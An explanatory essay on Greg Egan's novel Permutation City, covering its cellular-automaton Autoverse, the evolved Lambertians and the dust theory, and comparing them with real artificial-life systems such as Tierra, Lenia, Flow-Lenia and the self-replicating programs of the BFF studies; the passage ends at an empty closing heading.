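# The Autoverse and the Lambertians in Greg Egan's Permutation City: how creators lose authority over simulated life

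## What happens in Permutation City?

*Permutation City* (1994), by Greg Egan, is a science-fiction novel about people who live on as computer programs and a second form of life that evolves inside a simulation they own. The simulation, called the Autoverse, is a toy universe with its own simple physics. Over about three billion of its years, evolution there produces the Lambertians, an intelligent species of flying, insect-like creatures who develop a science of their world on their own. A small group of their makers eventually makes contact and explains how the Lambertians came to exist. The Lambertians consider this explanation but reject it in favor of their own. The makers' world then falls apart, while the Lambertians' world survives.

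Egan is an Australian writer, born in Perth in 1961, whose fiction draws heavily on mathematics, physics and computer science. He adapted parts of *Permutation City* from "Dust", a story published in *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine* in July 1992. Millennium published the first edition of the novel in London, and it won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award. It is the second book in a loose sequence, Subjective Cosmology, which runs from *Quarantine* (1992) to *Diaspora* (1997), according to SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg*. The summary below reveals the whole plot, including the ending.

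### Cellular automata

The book's invented science is based on a real mathematical object, the cellular automaton. This is a grid of cells, each holding a number. At every tick of a clock, a fixed rule gives each cell a new number based on its own value and its neighbours' values. The rule is the same for every cell, and nothing else changes the grid. For example, in a row of nine cells, each holding 0 or 1, the rule might be that a cell becomes 1 if it or either of its neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. If the row starts with a single 1 in the middle and 0s everywhere else, after three ticks the middle seven cells hold 1s.

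| Tick | Row of cells |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 |

The block of 1s grows by one cell on each side at every tick, while the cells themselves stay in place. The rule involves no chance, so anyone who starts from the same row will get the same three rows after it. The Autoverse works the same way, but in three dimensions and with whole numbers from 0 to 255 in its cells. Its rule lets some patterns hold together and behave like atoms.

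No earlier row could have led to the starting row in the table, which matters to the plot. Under this rule, a 1 stays a 1 and turns its neighbours into 1s, so a tick can never end with a lone 1, and somebody has to put it there. Mathematicians call a state with no possible predecessor a Garden-of-Eden configuration.

### Copies and the dust theory

A Copy is a person running as software, built from a scan of the body and brain. In chapter 3, Egan describes how medical models of patients improve until, by 2020, scanners can map single neurons. In 2024 a Boston neurosurgeon named John Vines runs the first conscious Copy, a Copy of himself. The Copy compares the experience to being buried alive and asks Vines to get it out. The technology spreads anyway, mostly among rich people who don't have long to live. By 2045 the very old and the terminally ill account for 98 percent of all Copies.

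Chapter 1 describes a Copy as "all physiology, no physics". Each organ is a sub-program that reproduces what a real liver or brain does without simulating its atoms, and a patchwork of shortcuts supplies the rest. Muesli tastes right because empirical rules imitate the effects of chewing, and the computer reduces a painting to a single grey rectangle when the Copy's back is turned.

Philosophers in the novel disagree about whether a simulation can be conscious. One camp argues that nobody gets wet when a computer models a hurricane. The other replies that "simulated consciousness" makes no more sense than "simulated addition", since a machine that carries out the steps of addition really is adding. Egan doesn't settle the dispute, but the story only works if the second camp is right, and he later applies the same assumption to the Lambertians.

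A Copy's position in 2050 is precarious. Even the richest think seventeen times more slowly than a living brain, and poorer ones run slower still on computing power rented from a world market. The law counts Copies as software, and in chapter 13 a detective explains that their testimony has no standing in court. When a weather-control project called Operation Butterfly buys up all the computing power on the open market, one Copy who relies on rented machines loses more than ten hours. Other Copies worry about what will happen when the public tires of immortal billionaires. Paul Durham, a Sydney insurance salesman, exploits that worry. In chapter 2 he offers to run a second version of a wealthy Copy for ever, where no one can reach it, for two million ecus (the novel's European currency).

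Durham is relying on the dust theory, not a secret computer. He believes that a conscious pattern exists wherever its states occur, in any order and in any material. The scattered events of the universe contain countless such patterns, as a heap of letters contains countless sentences, and each pattern experiences itself as whole and continuous. A simulated mind would therefore need no machine to continue, because its later moments already exist among those events.

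Durham's route to this idea takes up the chapters set in 2045. A Copy of Durham counts aloud from one to ten while the Durham outside tampers with the computation. At first the computer works out the Copy's state at longer and longer intervals, beginning with every thousandth of a second and ending with every ten seconds. Next it takes the moments in reverse, and then in random order. In the last trials the outside Durham cuts the model into pieces and spreads them over as many as a thousand clusters of processors around the globe. The Copy feels no gap. Each time, as far as he can tell, he has sat in a room and counted to ten. If he can assemble himself out of such fragments, he argues in chapter 12, then so can a universe, and ours is merely one solution to a "giant cosmic anagram". (The chapter headings are anagrams of the book's title.)

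Egan concedes in *The Dust Theory*, a question-and-answer page on his website, that the trials prove nothing, despite what the Copy thinks. His reason is that the starting state determines the final state, whatever route the computer takes between them. Egan does not take the theory very seriously himself, but Durham does, and he builds a business on it.

### Three worlds, one inside another

If the dust theory is true, Durham only has to start a world and it will continue without him. He starts the TVC universe, a cellular automaton named after Alan Turing and John von Neumann, two founders of the theory of computing, and the fictional Chiang. Its patterns are computers that endlessly build more computers around their edges. People who live on it should never run short of processing power, which every Copy on Earth has to own, rent or beg for.

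Durham sets up a Garden-of-Eden configuration, a state that no earlier state could have produced. He runs a minute or two of the TVC universe from it on ordinary computers, then deletes it. His reason for starting from such a state is partly personal. Egan explains that Durham has seemed to be a Copy and then, after a shutdown, woken to some other explanation of what he had been through. Durham argues that a world that began in a Garden-of-Eden state would allow only one explanation.

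Elysium is the society that the Copies and their descendants form inside the TVC universe, and its members are called Elysians. They have a city, a great deal of time, and the design for a planet in the Autoverse.

| World | What it runs on | Who lives there |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | Ordinary physics | Human beings, and Copies on Earth's computers |
| Elysium | Patchwork software on the computers of the TVC universe | Elysians |
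| The Autoverse | Its own cell rule, which Elysium's share of those computers works out tick by tick | The Lambertians and the rest of the life on Planet Lambert |

Earth and Elysium permanently lose contact after the launch. Nobody on Earth can observe the Elysians or shut them down. The Elysians, however, own the processors that run the Autoverse and can watch anything that happens there.

The Elysians' world is also less coherent than the Lambertians'. An Elysian is still a Copy, a bundle of separate approximations moving through scenery that software draws for whoever is looking. A Lambertian is made of simulated atoms, and the same rule governs its wings, the air under them and the rock below. So the Lambertians, although they are simulated inside the Elysians' world, have an underlying physics to discover, which the Elysians lack. Egan introduces this contrast early, in chapter 10,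 when Maria Deluca, the programmer who designs the planet, calls Copies a cheat and a mess because nothing they do follows from any deeper law. She adds that she would still rather be a "software mongrel" than dead.

### The people and the plot

Five characters matter to the story of the Lambertians.

- Maria Deluca is a Sydney programmer of thirty-one, short of work, who spends money she does not have on the Autoverse and hopes to earn enough to have her dying mother scanned.
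- Paul Durham sells insurance to Copies and spent ten years in a psychiatric ward before surgeons declared him cured, so that nobody he approaches can be sure he is sane.
- Elaine Sanderson is one of the rich Copies who pay Durham's price, and so one of the founders of Elysium.
- Dominic Repetto, who shares a surname with another of the paying clients, is an Elysian who takes part in the approach to the Lambertians.
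- Alisa Zemansky is another Elysian in the same party.

Two other threads run alongside theirs but have little to do with the Autoverse. Thomas Riemann, a German banker turned Copy, feels guilty about an old crime. Peer and Kate, two Copies from what the novel calls the slums, bribe the designer of Elysium's city to hide them in its code.

Deluca joins Durham's scheme without knowing it exists. In chapter 10 he offers her thirty thousand dollars, and the same amount again in computing time, for six months' work on a planet and a first organism from which complex life might evolve. He says the work will support a thought experiment. She believes him because a computer able to run such a planet would have to be far bigger than the planet itself, and she half suspects that she is taking advantage of a harmless eccentric. After a fraud squad detective visits her in chapter 13, she no longer thinks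 he is harmless. Neither she nor the detective considers that Durham might actually intend to run the planet.

Durham gives Deluca the commission in November 2050. The following year he launches the TVC universe, which contains his clients, a Copy of himself, a Copy of Deluca and her planet. The human Durham kills himself the same night. About seven thousand years later in Elysium's time, Durham's Copy wakes Deluca's Copy, who is furious with him. He tells her that life on Planet Lambert has produced the Lambertians and that he has lost the power to pause their world. They enter it with Repetto, Zemansky and a few others and explain to the Lambertians who made them. The Lambertians prefer a theory of their own, and Elysium starts to disappear. In its last moments, the Elysians launch another universe from a new Garden-of-Eden configuration, and Deluca persuades a reluctant Durham to come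 along.

The Elysians owned the hardware, had the design documents, and for most of Elysium's history could stop the Autoverse whenever they liked. The first question is how they lost that control and whether anything could have preserved it. That question is hard to separate from one about belief. Durham's party tells the Lambertians the truth about their origin, and the Lambertians reject it based on their own evidence and standards. They may have reasoned badly, or they may have reasoned as well as anyone could from inside the Autoverse. In the second case, a creator's word carries less authority than creators tend to suppose.

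The remaining question is about moral standing, which a being has if its interests count for their own sake. In chapter 13, Deluca is adjusting the cloud of gas that will form her planet when she notices that its universe contains no other stars. She thinks this is a shame because the future citizens of Lambert will be alone. Then she goes back to work, sure that none of them will ever exist.

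## How does the Autoverse work, and what did Maria Deluca add?

The Autoverse began as a tool for studying the origin of life. In chapter 13, Egan explains that its inventor, Max Lambert, hoped to watch self-copying molecules arise from simple chemical mixtures. Test-tube chemistry was expensive and hard to monitor, and accurate computer models of it took far too long to run. Early artificial life, such as computer viruses and machines that copied themselves inside simple cellular automata, ran quickly but revealed little about how real molecules could come alive. Lambert wanted something in between, so he invented his own chemistry, as real researchers have done on a smaller scale. By 2050 the Autoverse is mostly a hobby, and Deluca knows of only seventy-two people who would understand her work on it.

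### From numbers to bacteria

The rule that updates the Autoverse's cubic cells takes only a few simple sums. Egan never writes it out, but an invented example illustrates the idea. A cell's next number could be the sum of its current number and those of the six cells that share a face with it, minus 256 as many times as it takes to bring the result between 0 and 255. A cell holding 200, with neighbours holding 10, 20, 30, 5, 0 and 0, would add up to 265 and so hold 9 at the next tick. This rule would be too simple for chemistry, because two patterns would pass through each other unaffected. Lambert needed a rule under which patterns collide, stick together and break apart.

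A designer can define the rule for a small automaton by listing the result for every situation. The row of 0s and 1s described earlier needs only eight entries, since a cell and its two neighbours can hold 2 × 2 × 2 combinations. The Autoverse has far too many combinations to list, so its rule has to be a formula. The novel doesn't give the number of neighbours, but with six, the list would need 256<sup>7</sup> entries, or about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup>. At one byte per entry, it would fill some 72,000 terabytes. If diagonal neighbours count as well, each cell has 26 neighbours, and the list would have more entries than the Earth has atoms.

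In chapter 1, Deluca looks at the grid directly. The usual display shows a molecule as coloured balls joined by white rods, which is the viewing software's tidy summary. She slows the clock by a factor of ten billion and turns the summary off, and the balls and rods become a writhing mass of colour. When she slows it another hundredfold and zooms in, she can see single cells changing about once a second. A patch of gold spreads into a patch of blue, and then magenta overruns the gold. The cells stay where they are, and the pattern travels across them. (The colours are arbitrary, since a cell holding a number doesn't look like anything.)

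An Autoverse atom is a pattern of this kind that holds together. Egan compares atoms to hurricanes in a weather model, though he notes that atoms are far more stable. The programmer of a weather model writes rules only for small parcels of air, and hurricanes form when the parcels interact. The Autoverse's main program likewise keeps no record of atoms or molecules. To find a particular sugar molecule, Deluca has to search the grid for its pattern with a separate program, and she notices the delay. A conventional biochemical simulation could have located the molecule almost at once, because its molecules are only entries in a list.

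Together, her two slowdowns come to a factor of a trillion, so at the normal rate the grid must go through about a trillion ticks for every second she watches. That is hard to reconcile with a conversion in chapter 13, where most enthusiasts treat one cell per tick as the speed of light and the red atom as the size of hydrogen. Light crosses a hydrogen atom in about 3.5 × 10<sup>-19</sup> seconds, and a cell is smaller than an atom, so a trillion ticks amount to less than a millionth of a second. At that rate, Deluca would have to wait more than a century for a bacterium that divided every twenty minutes to divide once, but her cultures grow and die as she watches. Egan warns that the units aren't strictly translatable, and nothing in the plot depends on them.

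Lambert's rule produces thirty-two kinds of atom, each with its own name and colour. Red, green and blue atoms behave rather like hydrogen, carbon and oxygen. A red atom forms one bond, a green four and a blue two. Nutrose, the sugar that Autoverse bacteria eat, looks a lot like glucose, with a ring of five greens and one blue and smaller groups attached. But aqua isn't quite water, and yellow atoms aren't quite nitrogen. Egan compares the Autoverse to chess, which borrows from medieval warfare without simulating it.

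Lambert spent a decade looking for conditions in which life would start by itself, and failed. To reassure himself that an organism could at least function in the Autoverse, he built one by hand. This took twelve years, and he never went back to his original question. The organism, *Autobacterium lamberti*, is a simple cell with a wall and loose chromosomes, but no nucleus and no means of swimming. It makes all its complex molecules from nutrose, aqua and a few other simple ingredients. Like a real bacterium, it often makes mistakes when it copies its genes.

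### Three ways to simulate life

Computers in the novel can model every process of life, but not at every scale at once, so researchers have split into three camps. Traditional biochemists solve the equations of quantum mechanics for larger and larger pieces of a cell. They have modeled whole strands of DNA and patches of cell wall, but they spend more on each advance and learn less from it.

Copies, unlike the Autoverse, run on a patchwork of shortcuts. In Egan's prologue, when a Copy eats breakfast, the software tracks only nutrient levels in small parcels of saliva and doesn't simulate molecules of food dissolving. This works because the programmers already know what digestion does to muesli, but it couldn't be used to find out what an unfamiliar enzyme does to an unfamiliar sugar.

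Lambert gave the Autoverse its own physics instead of simulating real physics. Several thousand of his bacteria fit into a modest computer simulation, and everything they do follows from the cell rule. They don't necessarily behave like real bacteria, so most microbiologists in the novel consider them worthless. Enthusiasts like Deluca, however, want to know what kinds of physics can support life at all. Copies can't help answer that question because they have no physics of their own.

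The critic Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, reads this as a contrast between two research programmes, with Copies standing for artificial intelligence designed from the top down and Autoverse creatures for artificial life grown from the bottom up. The comparison with artificial life fits well. The comparison with artificial intelligence fits less well, because a Copy's brain is a model of one person's neurons rather than a set of hand-written rules for reasoning. Farnell also wrongly treats cellular automata as the digital equivalent of DNA. In the Autoverse, the automaton is the physics. Genes are long molecules made of atoms, the atoms are patterns of the automaton's cells, and a mutation changes the genes but not the automaton's rule.

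### The mutose experiment

*A. lamberti* mutated readily but didn't adapt. A real bacterium such as *E. coli* can adapt to a new source of stress within a few dozen generations, whereas strain after strain of *A. lamberti* died out. Lambert spent much of the last fifteen years of his life trying to find out why. By November 2050, people have spent sixteen years looking for one convincing case of natural selection in the Autoverse.

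Deluca's attempt starts with a poison she calls mutose. Wearing gloves that let her feel simulated objects, she makes it by swapping two groups on one of the green atoms in a nutrose molecule. The real sugars glucose and galactose differ in the same way. They have the same atoms in the same order, but with one pair of groups pointing the other way.

While Maria is holding the molecule, the physics of the Autoverse is suspended and the atoms behave like plastic balls on sticks. When she lets go, the cell rule applies again, and the ring shakes wildly until it settles into a new shape. This has always bothered her. She has thought about building tiny hands out of Autoverse atoms, so that only lawful forces would act on the molecule. But the thinnest rigid fingers would be half as thick as the entire ring, and nothing in the cell rule could make the hands copy the movements of her gloves. She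 concludes that "manipulating the contents of the Autoverse meant violating its laws". This applies to anyone outside the Autoverse, because each state of the grid follows from the one before, and changing anything from outside creates a state that doesn't. Watching breaks no laws, because the viewing software only reads the cells.

Maria sets up twenty-one cultures on mixtures ranging from pure nutrose to pure mutose. A trace of mutose makes almost no difference. As its share rises, the bacteria multiply more slowly, and at around 85 per cent the population stops growing. Above that, the cultures die out, and those with more mutose die sooner.

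*A. lamberti* breaks down sugar in stages much like those in real cells. Mutose harms the bacterium because it starts to digest the sugar before digestion goes wrong. The last column of the table gives the colours of some markers, initially green, that Deluca uses later.

| Stage | What an enzyme does to the sugar | Marker turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attaches an energy-rich group of atoms | Red |
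| 2 | Tightens the six-sided ring to five sides | Orange |
| 3 | Attaches a second energy-rich group | Yellow |
| 4 | Splits the ring into two fragments | Violet |

Stages 1 and 3 use energy, and the bacterium gets back twice as much after the ring has split. The original stage 4 enzyme can't split mutose because the group that Deluca moved is in the way, so the bacterium loses the energy it spent on every mutose molecule that reaches that stage.

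These figures allow a rough check on the 85 per cent. If the bacterium uses 2 units of energy on each molecule, and gets back 4 from nutrose and none from mutose, it gains 2 units on each nutrose molecule and loses 2 on each mutose molecule. If it processed both sugars equally, it would break even on a half-and-half mixture and starve if the share of mutose were any higher. At 85 per cent mutose, the 15 nutrose molecules in every hundred yield a net 30 units, enough to process only 15 of the 85 mutose molecules, or about one in six. So either the enzymes take up mutose much less readily than nutrose, or *A. lamberti* has another source of energy that Egan doesn't mention.

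Deluca expects the solution, if there is one, to come from the three genes that code for the bacterium's epimerases, the enzymes that come closest to being able to turn mutose back into nutrose. None of them can do it in their original form, but a lucky mutation might change that. So far no mutant has lasted more than a couple of generations. She can see part of the reason in the altered genes. Certain stretches are prone to particular copying errors, so most of the mutants repeat the same few unsuccessful changes, and a higher mutation rate would only repeat them more often. She has therefore spent five years tinkering with the way the bacterium corrects its copying errors, to make its mutations more varied instead of more frequent.

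Operation Butterfly then outbids her for computing power, and the network disconnects her. When she logs back on fifteen hours later, in chapter 4, no time has passed for the bacteria, because the network saved the state of the grid and resumes from there. As she watches, one of the dishes fades to brown and then starts to clear as its bacteria die. She notices a speck of healthy blue in the middle.

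She checks the epimerases first and finds nothing unusual. Next she marks some of the mutose and follows it through a surviving cell, as a biochemist would follow a radioactive tracer. The markers turn red, then orange, then yellow, as they would in any strain. At stage 4, where mutose has always got stuck, a yellow speck splits into two violet ones. The enzyme that splits the ring has changed so that the cavity where the reaction takes place fits mutose, and the bacterium splits the sugar without first turning it back into nutrose. Both sugars yield the same two fragments, so the rest of the process works as before.

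Deluca then grows the new strain on each sugar separately. It does well on pure mutose and dies at once on pure nutrose. It has lost the old enzyme, so mutose is now its food and nutrose its poison. At first she's puzzled that it didn't keep both abilities, as a real bacterium would have done. Then she laughs at herself for complaining that the first adaptation anyone has seen in the Autoverse isn't the best one possible. Natural selection favours whatever works at the time, and in a dish with little or no nutrose, a bacterium loses nothing by becoming unable to digest it.

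She also thinks she has settled an old argument. Sceptics led by Calvin held that the Autoverse could never be as rich as real biology, because its rule is deterministic while quantum mechanics gives the real world true randomness. Her strain does show that adaptation doesn't need true randomness. The molecules in the cell jostle each other in ways too complicated to predict, which appears to be random enough to cause copying errors. But one altered enzyme is weak evidence that the Autoverse can be as rich as real biology.

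Another weakness of the experiment is that Deluca has no idea why it worked this time. She plans to publish the genome of her starting strain in *Autoverse Review*, a journal with seventy-three subscribers, so that others can try the experiment. After her letter appears, a teenager in Kansas City complains that she can't reproduce the result, though she used a convoluted version of the experiment. Anyone who began with exactly the same grid would have to get the same result, but someone with only the genome might not.

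### A planet and its first organism

Durham contacts Deluca after reading her letter. In the commission he describes in chapter 10, he asks for "a sketch of a proof" that Autoverse life could be as rich and complex as life on Earth, which her work on one enzyme had left open. He calls the planet and its first organism a seed for a biosphere, a phrase from schemes for making dead planets habitable.

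Durham suggests a surface of thirty million square kilometres, roughly the area of Africa. He doesn't expect Deluca to place every atom, since she can describe the mountains and beaches statistically, and he thinks the whole description would fit into a couple of terabytes. In his three hundred pages of notes, he also suggests making the organism prone to copying its chromosomes an extra time, which might eventually make sexual reproduction possible.

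Durham concedes that all the computers on Earth could simulate little more than a tide pool. In chapter 13, Deluca roughly estimates the time involved for the detective. The organism might need a billion years to evolve into anything more exciting than algae, and the computer would run perhaps a trillion times slower than real time, so the simulation would take 10<sup>21</sup> years, or about seventy billion times the present age of the universe.

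*A. lamberti* would starve on such a planet, because it lives on nutrose, a sugar that somebody has to give it. The new organism has to make its own nutrose from air and sunlight, and Deluca expects this to be the hardest part. A direct translation of chlorophyll, the green pigment in plants, doesn't respond to light correctly, so she has to choose from substitutes that other enthusiasts have designed. She doesn't need the best one, because if the organism can survive and reproduce, its descendants may evolve something better.

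By April 2051, in chapter 15, she has two candidates. *A. lithophila* mutates more in each generation, but it reproduces slowly and is more vulnerable to climate changes. *A. hydrophila* multiplies faster and has a more stable genome, and the ocean protects it. Durham guesses that *A. lithophila* would give rise to a few promising species and then lose them all in one disaster. He expects *A. hydrophila* to accumulate many harmless mutations, some of which would turn out to be useful on land. He admits that he may be relying too much on what happened on Earth. *A. hydrophila* becomes the ancestor of all life on Planet Lambert.

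Deluca proposes giving the planet a past. Durham would have settled for a finished world, and she needs almost an hour on the phone to change his mind. She argues that if they present a ready-made planet, a sceptic can reply that it exists only because they put it there. It would be more convincing to start with a cloud of gas and dust and show that a whole range of such clouds would condense into suitable planets. To do this, she gives an ordinary planet-formation program the melting points, bond energies and other large-scale properties of Autoverse substances. The program works from these properties without computing any cells.

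Small changes to the cloud have large effects. Maria adds more blue and yellow atoms, hoping to give Lambert a thicker atmosphere. Instead, more than half the debris in the outer comet belt clumps together into an extra planet. Far fewer icy comets then strike Lambert, which ends up as a volcanic desert with thin air and almost no aqua. She halves the increase, runs the program again and sees a red sun reflected in water. By the end of the day, she has found a range of clouds that reliably produce a habitable Lambert, along with other planets to tug at its orbit and vary its climate, and comets to cause an occasional mass extinction. Lambert has no large moon, but she decides she can do without one.

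Gravity in the Autoverse was an unplanned side effect of Lambert's cell rule. Nobody expected to run an Autoverse big enough for gravity to matter, so several people tried to remove it to save computing time, but every attempt also lost the rich chemistry. Ricardo Salazar, a Peruvian mathematician, eventually proved that no such shortcut could work. At ordinary densities, Autoverse gravity closely follows Newton's law, weakening with the square of the distance. Egan doesn't explain how cells that hold whole numbers up to 255 and respond only to their neighbours could produce a force that fades so smoothly, which makes this one of the harder parts of the invented physics to accept.

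The Autoverse has no nuclear forces, so its stars can't burn by fusion. Their only heat comes from gas falling inward under gravity. In the real world, that would keep the Sun shining for tens of millions of years, but Egan stipulates that a large enough star in the Autoverse lasts for billions.

Real stars make most of the chemical elements, but Autoverse stars can't make any because they have no fusion. Deluca therefore has no explanation for the thirty-two kinds of atom in her cloud. She would like to work out where such a cloud could have come from, but she knows she'd never finish, so she takes it for granted. She also leaves the origin of the first cell unexplained. She has daydreamed about getting life to start by itself, as Lambert tried to do, but she's glad that Durham doesn't insist on it.

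When Durham reveals in chapter 17 that he means to run the planet after all, Deluca tells him he should have simulated real biochemistry instead, since it has at least produced intelligent life once. Durham replies that a real organism, modelled down to its particles, would have been too big to test in advance on any existing computer. If it failed after the launch, he'd have books and journals to consult but no experts. *A. lamberti* seemed safer to him. Deluca says she couldn't guarantee him intelligent life even if he ran the planet a billion times.

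### The edge of the grid

Deluca's design also has to specify what happens where the grid ends. A programmer can join opposite faces of the grid, so that whatever leaves on the left comes back in on the right and space is closed, with no edge. Alternatively, the programmer can leave the border open and decide what stands in for the outermost cells' missing neighbours.

Deluca leaves the border open, so the sun's light and stray gas can escape for good. In a closed space the light would have nowhere to go, and the whole system would heat up over billions of years. But the cell rule alone can't determine what happens at an open border, because some of the input has to come from outside. About seven thousand years later, by Elysium's clock, Durham uses the border to get in.

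## How close has real artificial life come to the Autoverse?

Programmers had evolved self-copying programs before Egan wrote the novel, and by 2024 they had seen such programs arise from random code. But no real system has gone from a simple cell rule to atoms, then to organisms, and then to evolution that keeps going. Existing systems rely on shortcuts that Autoverse life does without, such as a programmer-supplied instruction that copies code or a score that determines which patterns survive.

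### What existed by 1994

In the early 1950s, von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could build a copy of itself. Working with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, he designed a cellular automaton in which a large pattern reads a description of a machine, builds that machine and gives it a copy of the description. If the pattern reads its own description, it reproduces. In 1984, the computer scientist Christopher Langton published a much smaller pattern, a loop that copies itself but can't build anything else. Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flow-Lenia* that Langton's loops couldn't evolve because the copying introduced no variation. In 1999, five years after the novel came out, Hiroki Sayama produced loops that did evolve. So Lambert's problem in the novel, an organism that reproduces but doesn't adapt, resembles a real problem of the time.

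Langton also named the field of artificial life in 1987. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) says the new field aimed to study life as it could be as well as life as it is.

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, achieved adaptation, though not in a cellular automaton. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) introduced Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds a population of short programs that copy themselves. The programs compete for processor time and memory, which Ray treats as the counterparts of energy and living space. Ray wrote the first program by hand in 80 instructions, so about 750 copies would fill the 60,000-instruction memory.

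Almost any random change to ordinary machine code stops a program from working, so Ray gave Tierra a small language of 32 instructions, comparable in size to the genetic code. He also changed how programs refer to places in memory. An ordinary jump instruction gives an exact address, which may be wrong if code moves. In Tierra, a short pattern such as 0001 follows the jump, and the computer searches nearby memory for the complementary pattern, 1110. Ray borrowed this idea from proteins, which find each other by matching shapes rather than by location.

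The search could also end in a neighbour's code, which made parasites possible. These programs had lost their own copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Hosts immune to the parasites evolved, followed by "hyper-parasites" that exploited other programs. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the first program, while the largest had more than 23,000 instructions.

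Ray built his first organism by hand, as Lambert did, but its descendants adapted readily because he had designed the language to make useful mutations more likely. Deluca has a similar aim when she changes how *A. lamberti* corrects its copying errors. But one Tierran instruction can move a whole piece of code, while a bacterium in the Autoverse needs many molecules to copy a single gene.

Avida, a similar system from the mid-1990s, added a kind of food by giving programs extra processor time for carrying out calculations (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, *Computational Life*, 2024). Avida too begins with a hand-written ancestor, so neither system could show how self-copying starts.

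### A chemistry with a referee

An artificial chemistry consists of objects that stand in for molecules, rules for what happens when they meet, and a procedure for deciding which ones meet. In 1990, Walter Fontana built one out of mathematical functions. When functions f and g meet, f takes g as its input and produces a new function, f(g):

f + g → f + g + f(g)

The program then removes one of the three so that the total stays the same. The identity function returns whatever it receives, so when two copies of it meet, the result is a third copy. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that the identity function often took over Fontana's whole population. A population of identical functions that copy themselves perfectly cannot evolve any further.

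A more recent family of models deals with this by making the number of possible organisms enormous. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews the family's successive versions. In the most developed one, cells of 1,000 types lie on a 100-by-100 grid, and each connected patch of occupied cells counts as one organism. The program picks two occupied cells at random and runs the patch each belongs to through a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same input but otherwise follows no obvious pattern. If one patch scores 0.62 and the other 0.71, the second copies itself into the first one's place, and some of its cells die or mutate during the copying.

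The function can score patches of any size, so there may always be a larger patch with a higher score. Two cells in a given arrangement allow a million combinations of types, and ten cells allow 10<sup>30</sup>.

Earlier versions failed in different ways. The original was very slow and limited how far its organisms could grow. A version without space allowed unlimited growth, but selection was so strong that little variety survived. The next version put the cells on a grid but did not track which cells belonged to which organism, and it showed no meaningful adaptation.

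In the latest version of Hash Chemistry, organisms adapt and keep growing, partly because the program identifies each organism and copies it whole. The Autoverse's main program doesn't identify, copy or score organisms. It has no record of atoms, let alone bacteria. Even in Hash Chemistry, the score doesn't determine everything that happens. The population's average score rises at first and then falls because crowded patches interfere with each other.

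### Creatures that carry their own rules

Lenia, which Bert Chan introduced in 2019, is closer to the Autoverse, because its creatures are patterns that hold together under a rule for cells. Each cell holds a number between 0 and 1, which can be a fraction. At every step, the program takes a weighted average of the numbers around the cell, u, and works out a growth value:

G(u) = 2 exp(−(u − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1

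Here μ is the average at which a cell grows fastest, and σ sets how far the average can be from μ before the cell shrinks. If μ is 0.3 and σ is 0.05, an average of 0.3 gives a growth value of 1, while an average of 0.4 gives about −0.73. The cell's number then changes by a small fraction of that value. So a cell fills up when its surroundings are about right and empties when they are too sparse or too crowded.

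Some patterns in Lenia look like microscopic animals, but they are hard to find because patterns die out or spread across the whole grid under most rules. Flow-Lenia, a version by Plantec and colleagues, uses a similar calculation to determine where matter moves, so the total amount never changes. When they tried the same 105 random rules in both systems, most of the patterns in Flow-Lenia stayed compact, while most of those in Lenia vanished or spread.

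Matter in Flow-Lenia can also carry part of the rule, as an organism carries genes. When matter from two creatures arrives in the same cell, only one creature's version of the rule is kept there, and the creature that brings more matter is more likely to have its version kept. Creatures can therefore convert each other's matter into their own.

Farnell claims that the creatures in *Permutation City* evolve the underlying rules of their own space. He is wrong about the Autoverse, whose cell rule never changes, but his description roughly fits Flow-Lenia. Flow-Lenia also relies on the program to introduce mutations, which it does by occasionally altering the rule in a random ten-by-ten patch of cells. In the Autoverse, mutations are copying errors that follow from the physics.

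Plantec and colleagues ran these worlds for 500,000 steps, five times for each setting. New variants branched off from old ones, and some branches died out. The number of variants rose quickly and then levelled off, whatever the mutation rate. The team had expected more evolution in worlds where creatures had to find food, or where the program regularly removed matter and added new creatures. After correcting for the total amount of matter, they found that both kinds of world showed less evolutionary activity on average than the plain one. This measure rises when a variant gains matter or survives for a long time. In the plain world, the variants kept growing steadily more different from one another. But the team counted even the tiniest difference in the rule as a new species, so these figures are a poor measure of how many new kinds of creature evolved.

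### Replicators from random code

Lambert spent a decade trying to get life to start by itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed something similar with computer programs. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and cut it in half again. A running program could copy and change bytes anywhere in the joined pair, so each could overwrite the other. The programs had no task or reward. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

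The team credited this mainly to programs rewriting one another. Only 3 in 1,000 runs had a takeover in the first 128 rounds, so lucky starts seemed too rare to be the main cause. Mutation seemed unnecessary, since about half the runs in a test without it still ended in a takeover.

Two years later, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that included two of the same researchers, challenged that explanation. In *BFF*, they built a detector that could spot a self-copying program as soon as it appeared, before it spread. They then compared the original method with randomly generating or mutating programs.

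| Source of the programs | Average number tested before one copies itself |
|---|---|
| Pairs joined and run, as in 2024 | 5,000,000 |
| New programs, all bytes equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| New programs, useful bytes favoured | 94,000 |
| Mutation of 1 byte in 200, all bytes equally likely | 950,000,000 |
| Mutation of 1 byte in 200, useful bytes favoured | 1,900,000 |

In the rows marked "useful bytes favoured", half the bytes came from a small group of the instructions and the number 64, which helps a program copy itself to exactly the right place. Random search was faster than the soup only with this help. With all bytes equally likely, mutation at that rate needed 190 times as many programs as the soup did. So pairing programs isn't an especially powerful way to find a self-copying program, but the faster methods rely on the researchers' knowledge of what such a program needs. However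 it is found, a replicator can take over only if programs interact.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest self-copying program they could write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Neither version produced a replicator from random code, even after billions of executions, though a hand-written one often took over when they added it. They suspect that the length of the simplest replicator strongly affects whether one emerges. If so, Lambert's failure is unsurprising, because his simplest known organism took twelve years to build and Autoverse chemistry has no built-in copying instruction.

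### Searching with AI models

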